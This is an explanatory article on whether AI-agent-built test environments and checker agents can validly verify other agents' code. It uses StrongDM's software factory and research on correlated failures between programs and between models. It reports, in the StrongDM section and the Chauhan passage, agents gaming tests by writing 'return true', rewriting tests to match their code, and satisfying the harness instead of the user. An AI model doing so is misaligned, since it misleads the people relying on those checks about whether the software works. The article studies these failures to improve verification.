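# Validity of agent-built simulation environments used to check other agents' work

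## What agent-built checks consist of and when their verdicts are valid

Software testing means running a program under chosen conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. Until recently, people wrote both the program and its tests, and colleagues often read the code before release. AI agents now do much of this work. An agent is a large language model (a system that learns from text to produce text and code) with tools such as a command line or a browser, which it uses over many steps to finish a task. Some agents write whole programs, while others write the tests, build imitations of the outside services the program depends on, act as its users and judge the result.

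The builder is the agent whose work is being checked, and the checker is the agent or group of agents that creates or runs the check. Such checks are fast and don't require anyone to read the code. But a pass is useful only if it predicts that the software will work for real people on real services. A checker that misunderstands the task in the same way as the builder will accept the builder's mistake. If a simulated service behaves differently from the real one, the check can pass broken software or fail working software.

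### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling who may use which of a firm's computer systems, has published a detailed example. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes what the company calls a software factory. Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, formed a team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan in July 2025 on the principle that nobody would write code by hand. The rules they published in February 2026 also forbid people to review the code. StrongDM's *Techniques* compares the code to the weights of a machine-learning model, because the team infers whether it is correct from its outward behaviour and does not examine its internal structure.

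The process starts from a specification, which may be a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing codebase. Agents write the software, run it and use the results in their next attempt. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, this loop continues until the software passes a set of withheld scenarios and keeps passing them.

McCarthy gives several reasons for checking the software this way. The agents made little progress without tests and more with them, but then began to take shortcuts, such as writing "return true". For example, a function that is supposed to check whether an employee may open a file could always return true, and it would pass a test that tries only an employee with permission. An agent can also rewrite a test inside the codebase to match the code.

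Ordinary tests were also too rigid. Much of the team's software contains language models, so two runs can produce different wording that serves the user equally well. An assertion that compares the output with one expected value would reject good results. The last obstacle was that commercial services limit how many requests a customer may send, treat unusual traffic as abuse and often charge for use.

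The team answered the first two problems with scenarios and a measure it calls satisfaction. A scenario describes what a user sets out to do, from beginning to end. The team often keeps scenarios outside the codebase, much like a holdout set, which is data that model developers keep out of training so they can test a model on material it has not seen. A holdout set becomes less useful as its results feed back into development. A language model judges the runs, and satisfaction is the fraction of all observed runs, across all scenarios, that would probably satisfy the user.

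The team built working replicas of the outside services, called digital twins, that keep data between requests and imitate each service's visible behaviour. The twins cover Okta (which manages employees' logins), Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against them, including failures that would be dangerous to provoke on a live service.

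In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (2026), Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, describes how the twins were built. He had seen a demonstration as an invited guest in October 2025. As he understood it, the team gave a coding agent the full public documentation of a service's API (the requests other programs may send to it and the replies they get) and had the agent write an imitation of the service as a self-contained program. The agent could then add a simplified user interface. Willison quotes Taylor, who created the twins, as saying that the target was full compatibility with the most popular public client libraries, the ready-made code programmers normally use to talk to these services. If such a library works unchanged against the twin, the twin reproduces at least the behaviour the library relies on. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* describes a further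 step, in which the team compares each twin with the live service until it stops finding differences.

A screenshot in Willison's account illustrates a run. Simulated employees with Okta identities join the Slack twin and introduce themselves to their new colleagues. They will soon need access to other simulated systems, and the software under test is meant to manage those permissions.

A research group worked this way. Willison noted in a comment reproduced on frontpage that StrongDM did not yet build its core product like this. Commoncog's *Reflections on the Software Dark Factory Q&A* (2026) reports that Taylor and Chauhan had left the company by June to found a business that helps other firms set up their own software factories.

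### The parts of a check and who made them

An agent-built check has four parts. The input is the situation in which the builder's output has to perform. The environment is everything the output runs against: replica services, simulated users (language models that play a person with a goal), data and test code. The oracle determines the correct result, and the verdict is the check's resulting decision. The harness is the code that connects these parts by setting up the environment, running the output and recording the verdict.

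| Part | In StrongDM's factory | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Scenarios that describe a user's task from start to finish | People and models together |
| Environment | Twins of six services, simulated users, invented data | Agents, from public documentation and client libraries |
| Oracle | A language model that judges each run | A model developer; StrongDM supplies the scenario |
| Verdict | Satisfaction, a fraction between 0 and 1 | The harness, by counting the oracle's judgements |

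The sources differ on who writes the scenarios, so the first row is less certain than it looks. A StrongDM blog post assigns the scenarios to people, who define what the system should do and which constraints matter before the agents take over. StrongDM's *Factory*, an overview of the project, states that models synthesise every artifact and that people specify intent and correct the system as a whole. The caption to one of McCarthy's screenshots mentions "synthetic scenario curation". In *Building Attractor*, a discussion of the announcement on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a team member described using language models to develop first the specification, then the validation harness and then the implementation. Most likely, people decide what matters and choose among scenarios that models have largely written.

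Information that does not come from a language model enters the check at only a few points: what people ask for and which scenarios they keep, the vendors' documentation and client libraries, and the comparison of twins with live services. Everywhere else, the check compares one model's interpretation of the task with another's, which affects how much it can reveal.

The builder and the checker need not be the same model. StrongDM's *Weather Report* (2026), a running log of which model does which job, listed OpenAI's gpt-5.3-codex as the preferred model for implementation in February 2026. StrongDM's *AI Weather Report* (2026), a copy of that month's full table, listed Anthropic's opus-4.6 for orchestrating quality assurance. The builder and checker therefore came, at least in part, from different companies at that time. Neither table lists a model for scoring satisfaction.

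### Replicas in code and models that improvise

StrongDM's twins are one of two kinds of simulated service. Each twin is a program that an agent writes once and that then runs without a language model. The same request on the same stored data gets the same reply, so the team can replay a failure exactly.

The alternative is to give a language model each request and the service's documentation, and have it reply as if it were the service. This saves the work of writing a replica, and the model can produce plausible replies to requests that nobody foresaw. But it must reconstruct the service's current state from the text of earlier exchanges, and it may answer the same request differently on another occasion. Its errors may therefore appear in one run and not in the next, whereas a faulty coded replica gives the same wrong reply every time, so comparing it with the live service can expose the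 fault and allow it to be fixed.

In StrongDM's factory, the services are code, but the simulated users and the judge are models, so running the same scenario twice may produce different verdicts.

Coded stand-ins also vary in how much they do. The simplest is a mock, which returns prepared answers in place of a real component. One participant in the Hacker News discussion had 22 stand-ins for outside services and explained why some could stay simple. Recording the call was nearly enough for an e-mail service, because sending an e-mail does not change the sender's own inbox. Databases and file storage needed more, because programs read back what they have written. In access control, a mock can hide a serious error. If an employee is dismissed and the builder's software removes someone else's permissions, a mock that returns "done" for every request gives no sign of the mistake. A twin with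 stored state still lists the dismissed employee as an active user, so a person or program that checks the list can find the error.

### The objection that builder and checker share limitations

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) calls it circular for agents to test agent-built code, because the same class of technology writes the code and judges whether it works. The essay argues that testing is useful because a human tester's assumptions and oversights differ from the programmer's. When one model does both jobs, they differ less, and a greater variety of tests cannot fully remove the risk that the model misses the same thing in both roles. The essay also cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It describes writing "return true" to pass a test as a crude example and predicts subtler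 ones.

The objection has little force for defects such as crashes, which appear in the record of the run whichever model reads it. A defender of the method made this argument on Hacker News and ranked checks by how much feedback they draw from the environment. In this ranking, a second model that only reads the code adds little, compilers and tests add more, and scenarios that imitate a customer using the product add the most. When pressed, the defender admitted having no evidence that agent-written scenarios add more than agent-written tests.

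Feedback from the environment does not help when the builder and the checker share a mistaken assumption that nothing in the simulated world contradicts. Suppose a feature must be closed to users from a certain country. The builder reads the user's country from a request header called X-Country and documents this. The checker reads the documentation, sends requests with different countries in the header, and passes the software because it blocks the right ones. But the sender fills in the header, so anyone in the barred country can get through by naming another country. Both agents wrongly trusted the header. Keeping the scenario outside the codebase does not prevent this, because the checker reaches the mistaken belief without looking at the code. How often this happens depends on how far the two models' errors coincide, which nobody can settle by argument.

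The replicas have the same problem. In the Hacker News discussion *Software factories and the agentic moment*, the commenter d0liver observed that if the agent gets the imitation API wrong, the results of testing against it will be wrong too. Another commenter, rileymichael, a former StrongDM customer, doubted that anyone could reproduce a service from its documentation alone and predicted constant breakage. StrongDM compares its replicas with the live services, which directly answers d0liver's objection but only partly answers rileymichael's, because a replica that matches today may not match after the vendor's next update.

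*How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (Chauhan, 2026) lists among the ways a factory can fail a verifier that checks the wrong assertion, an agent that learns to satisfy the harness instead of the user, and a twin that drifts away from the production service. Its procedural remedies are to keep the validator out of the builder's reach and to accept a bug fix only if the failure occurs before the change and disappears after it. The second rule is a good one because it proves that the check can detect the defect being fixed, but it doesn't prove that the check can detect defects nobody has reported yet.

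A customer can't judge from any of this how reliable the factory's passes are. Several critics on Hacker News complained that StrongDM had published no defect rates or quantitative evaluation. The Stanford essay argues from how such systems work and contains no measurements. It notes that no industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score, and that no audit method covers software that agents built and tested against replicas. Without these, a buyer who learns that the score exceeded the vendor's threshold can't tell what that means.

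### What a pass is worth

A check is valid to the extent that its verdict in simulation predicts the verdict that real use would give on the same output. A check can err by accepting a defective output (a false pass) or by rejecting a sound one (a false alarm).

Three quantities determine how far to trust a pass:

- *d* is the share of the builder's outputs that are defective, meaning that they would fail in real use;
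- *m* is the chance that a defective output passes the check;
- *a* is the false-alarm rate, the chance that a sound output fails it.

Of all outputs, a fraction *dm* are defective and pass, while a fraction (1 − *d*)(1 − *a*) are sound and pass. The chance that an output is defective, given that it passed, is the first group divided by both together:

P(defective | pass) = *dm* / (*dm* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *a*))

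If *d* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.05, then 1,000 outputs include 200 defective ones and 800 sound ones, and 760 of the sound ones pass. The number of defective outputs that pass is still unknown.

| *m* | Defective outputs that pass | Sound outputs that pass | Overall pass rate | Defective share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20 | 760 | 78% | 2.6% |
| 0.50 | 100 | 760 | 86% | 11.6% |
| 0.95 | 190 | 760 | 95% | 20.0% |

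The check in the last row passes defective and sound outputs at the same rate, so an output that passes still has a 20% chance of being defective, as it did before the check. Yet this row has the highest pass rate, because a check that misses more defects passes more outputs if the builder is unchanged. This arithmetic also applies to satisfaction, counting runs instead of programs. A score of 86% could come from software that satisfies users 80% of the time and a judge that passes half of the failures. A threshold on the score alone therefore cannot serve as the missing standard.

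A poor check can still have a low share of defects among its passes if the builder produces few defects. With *d* = 0.02 and *m* = 0.5, only about 1.1% of passes are defective, fewer than in the first row of the table, although the check misses half of the defects. False alarms have less effect on this share. Raising *a* from 0.05 to 0.3 in the first row increases it only from 2.6% to 3.4%, though it also sends 240 sound outputs back for needless repair instead of 40.

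Satisfaction in the test forecasts satisfaction in real use only if the scenarios also occur in the test about as often as the matching situations occur among customers. The measure gives every failed run equal weight, but some failures are worse than others. For access-control software, one run in a thousand that gives a stranger access may matter more than fifty in which an employee has to request access twice.

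Everything therefore depends on *m*, which is the hardest of the three to learn. A team can count the defects its check catches, but it needs another source of truth to find the ones it misses, such as production incidents, a trial on the live service or deliberately planted defects.

The defects used to measure *m* must also be of the kind that this builder makes. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of a builder's defects are slips in the code, of which the check misses 5%, and half are misreadings of the task that the checker shares, of which it misses 90%. The true *m* is the average, 0.475, and with *d* and *a* as in the table, 11.1% of passes are defective. A team that measured the check only on slips would put *m* at 0.05, and the same formula would give 1.3%, less than an eighth of the true figure. Measuring on a builder's first drafts can also make *m* too low, because by the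 time the loop ends the builder has repaired the defects that the check exposed, and those that remain are more often ones it does not detect.

A measured *m* also doesn't carry over when the models change. In June 2026 StrongDM switched the model that orchestrated its quality assurance from Anthropic's opus-4.7 to OpenAI's gpt-5.5, which it also recommended as the default for everyday tasks. In September it switched again, to gpt-5.6-sol. A figure for *m* from February, when an OpenAI model wrote the code and an Anthropic model ran the quality assurance, would describe a pairing that was no longer in use by the summer.

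## Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

A team that has no measured value of *m* can calculate one by multiplying error rates only if the errors are independent, meaning that the checker is no more likely to be wrong where the builder is wrong than anywhere else. If the errors were independent and the builder and the checker were each wrong on one input in a thousand, both would be wrong on one in a million, and the check would catch 99.9% of the builder's errors.

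Long before AI agents wrote code, engineers relied on the assumption that separately written programs rarely make the same mistake. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. With only two programs, the system can compare them and react when they disagree. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) gives two examples. On the Airbus A310, the system that moved the slats and flaps disconnected itself if its two programs differed by too much. A Swedish railway system near Gothenburg turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. The safety of both systems depended on the assumption that their programs would rarely share a mistake.

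### How uneven difficulty produces shared errors

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows mathematically why separately written programs don't fail independently, even if their programmers never communicate. The model starts from everyone who might write a program for a given specification. Each input *x* has a difficulty *t*(*x*), the chance that the program written by a randomly chosen programmer gets it wrong. The average error rate is E[*t*], the mean of *t* over all inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs in use.

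Now choose two authors separately. On any particular input their errors really are independent, so both are wrong with probability *t*(*x*)². But nobody knows in advance which input will come next, so the overall chance is the average of *t*² over the inputs. By the definition of variance, this is

P(both wrong) = E[*t*²] = (E[*t*])² + Var(*t*)

The term (E[*t*])² is what a person gets by multiplying the two error rates. Var(*t*) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if all the inputs that occur are equally difficult. Dividing by E[*t*] gives the chance that the second author is wrong where the first is:

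P(second wrong | first wrong) = E[*t*] + Var(*t*) / E[*t*]

If one program fails on an input, that input is probably one of the hard ones, so a separately written program is more likely to fail on it too.

Suppose each of two authors has a 0.1% chance of error on the 99% of inputs that are easy, and a 50% chance on the 1% that are hard. In a million inputs, each author makes about 990 errors on easy inputs and 5,000 on hard ones, for a total of 5,990, or 0.6%. Both authors are wrong on about one easy input and 2,500 hard ones, so the second author is wrong in about 42% of the cases where the first is. Multiplying the two average error rates would have given only 36 joint errors.

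Two programs with low error rates can still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because the excess comes from the variance across inputs in *t*, the probability that a program fails on a given input. If *t* were 0.006 for every input, the programs would fail just as often on average, but they would fail together on only about 36 inputs per million.

Adding more authors reduces failures less than one might expect. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that fail on two inputs in ten thousand. If the programs failed independently, a vote among five of them would reduce failures by a factor of more than 100,000. When Eckhardt and Lee assumed that some inputs were harder than others, the reduction was only about a hundredfold, and seventeen programs were needed to bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Voting can even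 increase failures. On an input that 60% of authors get wrong, a single program fails 60% of the time, while a vote among three fails 65% of the time. The same would be true of a panel of language models that votes on a verdict.

### When the authors use different methods

In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to authors who work in different ways, for example with different programming languages or testing routines. Each method has its own difficulty function, because an input that defeats one method may be easy for another. If one author uses method A and the other uses method B, then

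P(both wrong) = E[*t*_A] × E[*t*_B] + Cov(*t*_A, *t*_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. If inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the pair fails on the same input less often than it would if the failures were independent.

Varying the overlap between the two methods' hard inputs in the earlier example shows how much this can matter. Each method keeps its average error rate of 0.6%, and 1% of inputs are still hard for it.

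| Overlap between the hard inputs | Joint errors per million inputs | Chance that B is wrong where A is |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2,501 | 42% |
| Half | 1,256 | 21% |
| None | 11 | 0.2% |
| Independence, for comparison | 36 | 0.6% |

Using a different method for each program helps to the extent that different inputs become hard for each one. If the hard inputs still partly overlap, the programs will fail together far more often than they would if their errors were independent.

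Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They know of one case, from an experiment in which researchers planted errors in programs, but call it rather contrived. They also point out that a very different method can still be a poor choice. If method B is much less reliable than method A, a pair with one program written with each may fail together more often than two programs written with A. A checker that differs from the builder but is much weaker has the same drawback.

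A team cannot use either model to calculate the risk for a new task, because estimating *t*(*x*) takes many separately written programs for the same specification. Researchers have estimated it this way in experiments, but a team that needs one program is unlikely to pay for dozens.

### The 1986 experiment with students

Knight and Leveson had 27 students write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The specification lists fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, and rules for combining them into a decision.

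The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. They gave each student fifteen example inputs with the expected results, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They used a different set of tests for each program, so that a shared set could not filter out faults the programs had in common. They then ran the accepted programs on a million random inputs. Each run produced 241 true-or-false results, and a program failed on an input if it crashed or if any result differed from a reference program's.

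Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. To find out whether the rare failures fell on different inputs, Knight and Leveson assumed that the programs failed independently. They used each program's failure rate to calculate P₀, the chance that no program fails on an input, and P₁, the chance that exactly one does. The chance that two or more fail is then 1 − P₀ − P₁.

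If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times in a million. In the experiment, this happened 1,255 times, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. Three or more programs failed on 704 of those inputs, and eight failed on two of them.

Some shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. But the same mistake doesn't always lead to the same failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. Each of their programs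 failed between 71 and 206 times for this reason, but their failures coincided only eight times.

All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had found by then involved programs from both universities, so bad habits learned in the same course don't fully explain them. Inexperience doesn't either, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

The result was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some advocates of N-version programming of making inaccurate statements about their work.

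### The 2026 repetition with coding agents

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents instead of students. The agents received the original specification and the same fifteen examples, with no suggested algorithm. Five coding tools, running 23 models between them, wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, producing one program for each of 69 configurations.

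Of these, 48 passed 200 random tests and entered the main experiment. Of the other 21, twelve did not deliver the required program, five crashed immediately and four gave wrong results. The researchers ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a new reference program.

Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

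Most of these joint failures came from one geometric mistake. Condition 9 is true if the data include three points, a set number of positions apart, that don't fit inside a circle of a given radius. To decide this, a program needs the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many agents used the circumcircle instead, the circle that passes through all three. The two circles differ only when the triangle has an angle of more than 90°. The smallest enclosing circle then has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle is larger.

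A circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) encloses the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the specified radius is 6, a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly reports that the points don't fit. Condition 14 includes the same test, and agents made the same mistake there.

The mistake often has no effect, because condition 9 is true anyway if another group of three points in the data really is too large for the circle. This helps explain why such a common fault caused so few failures and why the admission test didn't remove it. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

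The paper's totals exactly match a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and two others shared ten different failures. On those 419 inputs, *t* was about 0.375, while on almost all others it was close to zero. The agents' results therefore resembled the invented example with a few hard inputs.

The table compares the two experiments. It includes values calculated from the published counts: the chance that a second program fails on an input where the first fails, and the 1986 average for three-program votes.

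| | 1986, students | 2026, coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program, in a million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Most programs that failed on one input | 8 | 18 |
| Chance that a second program fails where the first does | 1.8% | 15% |
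| Average failures when three programs vote | 37 | 131 |

For a builder and a checker, the chance that the second program fails where the first does is more relevant than the number of joint failures, and it was about eight times as high among the agents as among the students. The agents seem closer to independence when judged by joint failures, with 3.7 times the expected number compared with ten times for the students. But this count treats an input the same whether two programs fail on it or eighteen. The agents' expected number, 115, is also unusually high because one poor program with 10,469 failures accounts for about 85 of it.

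Some of this overlap could come from the same model making the same mistakes, since each model wrote up to three of the programs. But the overlap also occurred between tools. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 87 of the 158 pairs from different tools failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of the 52 pairs from the same tool. Measuring how much a shared model adds to the effect of shared difficulty would need comparisons designed for that purpose.

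### What voting gained

Redundancy still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 groups of three programs and counted an input as a failure if at least two of the three got it wrong. The average fell from 387 failures per single program to 131 per group. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, while the worst single program failed on 10,469.

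Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made, including over ten thousand failures of the worst program, but not the circumcircle mistake in any group where two programs had it. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been about 0.3 failures instead of 131.

Voting helped the students' programs more. Their average number of failures fell from 702 to 37, because fewer of them failed on the same inputs. Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were still less reliable than some single programs. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular group's reliability.

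### From voting programs to a builder and a checker

Some checkers calculate the expected result from the specification, much as a second author would, and compare it with the builder's result. Inputs that are hard for the builder are then likely to be hard for the checker too, and for those inputs *m* is much higher than the checker's general error rate.

The percentages from the experiments are upper limits for this kind of check, because two programs that fail on the same input may give different wrong results, which a comparison would detect. For a yes-or-no result, such as whether an employee may open a file, two wrong answers are always the same, so a comparison can't detect the error.

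Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, analysed what happens when developers run two programs on the same inputs and repair them wherever they disagree. In the worst case, whenever both programs fail on an input, they give the same wrong output, so the comparison never reveals these joint failures. As testing continues, each program becomes more reliable but the joint failures remain, until the two programs fail only on the same inputs.

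In the earlier example, a builder with 5,990 errors could repair 3,489 of them this way. Its checker would share the remaining 2,501, so another pass from the same checker would add no information. The checker's own errors can also lead to new defects. A disagreement doesn't show which side is wrong, so the builder may change a correct result to match the checker.

#### Ambiguous specifications

Two authors can also reach the same wrong result because the specification is ambiguous and both misread it the same way. Ambiguity is a separate cause from difficulty, since a more skilled author would not necessarily do better.

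Unclear specifications explain few of the shared faults in the two experiments. Knight and Leveson took a specification that earlier researchers had tried out and rewrote it to remove ambiguities, and in their opinion none of the shared faults came from its wording. Ron and colleagues conclude that most errors come from weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis of the faults supports this only for conditions 3 and 10. The agents got the geometry of enclosing circles wrong even though the specification describes them clearly.

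Conditions 3 and 10 are true if three points form an angle smaller than π − ε or larger than π + ε, where ε is a parameter. The specification lets the programmer measure the angle in either direction, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic. But it also requires programs to compare numbers to only six significant digits.

Suppose the angle is 0.001002 radians and π − ε is 0.001003. The angle is less than π − ε, so the condition is true. If the angle is measured in the other direction, it is 6.282183 and is compared with π + ε, which is 6.282182. Both round to 6.28218 at six digits, so the program treats them as equal and the condition is false. The reference program measured angles one way, and some programs by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro measured them the other way. The researchers counted the resulting mismatches as failures, although the specification permits both ways of measuring.

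Ambiguity probably matters more in everyday work than in these experiments. A software factory such as StrongDM's may start from a few sentences or a screenshot, which leave much more to interpretation than a specification that researchers have already debugged.

How often the checker misses the builder's misreadings depends on whether the two agents interpret the text separately. Suppose 30% of agents misread a certain sentence. If both agents read it on their own, both are wrong 9% of the time, and the checker misses 30% of the builder's misreadings. If they work from one shared interpretation, such as a plan written by a third agent, both are wrong 30% of the time, and the checker misses all of the builder's misreadings.

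In Popov and Littlewood's model, when something affects both programs' authors at once, their errors are no longer independent even on a single input, and a second variance is added to the chance of a joint error. Here that variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which raises the chance from 0.09 to 0.30. Popov and Littlewood suggest the same approach for wrong instructions that a project sends to all its teams.

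Salako and Strigini (2013) point out in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that most models of this kind assume developers work in strict isolation. Builders and checkers often don't. In the earlier X-Country header example, the checker picked up the builder's mistake by reading the builder's documentation, and a checker that reads the code before writing its tests is even less isolated. The Eckhardt–Lee formula may underestimate joint errors for such pairs.

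#### Judging a result can be easier than producing it

A checker doesn't have to solve the whole problem again. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) extends Eckhardt and Lee's approach to a main program and a separate checker. In one example, the main program calculates the sine of a number, and a very simple checker can reject any result above 1 without calculating a sine. The checker misses wrong results below 1, but it is unlikely to share the main program's mistakes. If a calculation can be reversed, a checker can run it backwards from the result and see whether it arrives at the original input.

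The circumcircle mistake is also easier to catch than to avoid. If a program reports that three points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6, a checker can try many positions for the circle's centre and measure the distance from each to the three points. If any centre is within 6 of all three, the report is wrong, and the checker has shown this without using the formula for the smallest enclosing circle. The search may miss a circle that only just fits, but it is useful as a second method because these borderline cases are different from the flat triangles that the agents got wrong.

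The same mathematics shows how much an easier task could help. Let *u*(*x*) be the chance that the checker overlooks a wrong result on input *x*. Then, counting each input as one case,

*m* = E[*u*] + Cov(*t*, *u*) / E[*t*]

The builder in the earlier example gets 0.1% of easy inputs and 50% of hard ones wrong. If the checker overlooks 5% of errors on easy inputs and 50% on hard ones, its miss rate averaged over all inputs is about 5%, but it misses 43% of the builder's errors. If judging is easier, so that the checker overlooks only 10% of errors on hard inputs, *m* drops to 9%, which is a large improvement but still nearly twice the checker's average miss rate.

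Popov and Strigini warn against assuming that a checker helps without measuring its effect. Many engineers accept checkers as good practice because a checker is simpler than the program it checks and seems to have little in common with it. The belief that programs written by separate teams would fail independently seemed just as reasonable until researchers tested it. How well a checker works also depends on the program it checks, because different programs produce different wrong results.

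#### A single specification

Both experiments used the same specification, so they are a narrow basis for a general estimate of *m*. The task is small, with student programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. It also involves a lot of geometry, where many authors can make the same error by taking the same tempting shortcut. On other tasks, the errors might be more spread out or more concentrated.

The 2026 totals also depend on which agents were chosen. None of the eleven admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex tool failed on any of the million inputs, so the circumcircle mistake was common but far from universal. A selection with more models like the ones that wrote those programs would have produced fewer joint failures. Each configuration also wrote only one program, so another run could give different numbers.

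Both experiments also gave each program self-contained inputs, so their results don't cover errors that appear only when software keeps data between requests or depends on an outside service.

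## How shared model lineage makes a checker miss the builder's errors

In the 2026 repetition, agents running in different companies' tools made the same geometric mistake, so the task itself can account for much of the error two models share. Models may also share errors because of a common origin. The builder and the checker may be the same model, two versions from one provider, or two products adapted from one base model. One may have learned from text that the other wrote. The term model lineage covers all these connections.

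Researchers can separate the effect of shared lineage from that of task difficulty by giving related and unrelated models the same tasks. If related models fail on the same tasks as each other more often than unrelated models do, difficulty alone can't explain the difference.

### Programs from the same model and from different models

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on 224 programming-contest problems, chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard to show differences. Twelve models wrote programs in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, using three prompts: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model made five attempts at every combination of problem, language and prompt, for a total of about 200,000 programs.

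The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. Another 40% were fully correct, and the remaining 19% passed the basic tests but failed others. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and, on average, about 21 edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows.

To measure whether two programs fail together, suppose that a problem has *T* tests, of which one program fails *F*₁ and the other *F*₂. If the failures were independent, the programs would be expected to share *E* = *F*₁*F*₂/*T* of them. The co-failure statistic compares this with the observed number, *O*:

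*Z* = (*O* − *E*) / √*V*, where *V* = *F*₁*F*₂(*T* − *F*₁)(*T* − *F*₂) / (*T*²(*T* − 1))

If two programs each fail three of ten tests, they would share 0.9 failures on average by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If they fail the same three, *Z* is 3. A *Z* of zero means the overlap is what independence predicts, and a negative *Z* means the programs tend to fail on different tests.

The average score on ordinary tests was 2.04. The score's baseline assumes that all tests are equally hard, so the score includes the effect of uneven difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. Shared lineage had a further effect, as two programs from the same model scored 0.36 higher than two from different models. Using the same prompt instead of different ones made a difference of only 0.03. Most of the overlap therefore remained when the models differed, and asking for an unconventional solution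 did almost nothing to reduce it.

The average *Z* rose to 3.39 on edge cases, partly because the highest possible *Z* increases with the number of tests. That maximum is √(*T* − 1), where *T* is the number of tests, so it is 3 for ten tests and about 4.4 for the average number of edge cases. Dividing each score by its maximum gives an ordinary correlation of roughly 0.68 for the ordinary tests and 0.77 for the edge cases, so overlap grew, but proportionally less than the raw scores did. The gap between same-model and different-model pairs also widened, from about 0.12 to 0.18 on this corrected scale.

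Nogueira and colleagues then had groups of programs vote. They divided the improvement from voting by the improvement expected if the programs failed independently.

| How the programs in a group were chosen | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| At least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
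| Same prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| At least two prompts | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most, but even mixed groups got less than half of the possible gain. On average, a single program was fully correct 88% of the time, compared with 90% for a vote of three and 91% for a vote of five.

Overlap varied widely between pairs of models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini-2.0-flash had the lowest, with a *Z* of 0.80, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2 had one of the highest, at 2.40. Each pair combines models from two different companies, so a team could not have identified the pair with less overlap from the providers' names alone.

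Programs that fail in different ways can also share a misunderstanding, which counts of shared failures can miss. The researchers read about 650 faulty programs, including 34 for a problem about which cells on a grid are connected. Those 34 failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals such as the grid's dimensions and ignoring how the cells were arranged. Eleven came from one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B.

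All these figures come from small or older models. The twelve models include GPT-4.1-mini and several with 7 to 16 billion parameters. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest frontier models, partly because of cost.

### Accurate models often give the same wrong answer

A checker that works out its own answer and compares it with the builder's will miss an error if both arrive at the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, using more than 350 models. The rate was 60% for 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, where random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. It was 42% for 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options and chance would give 13%.

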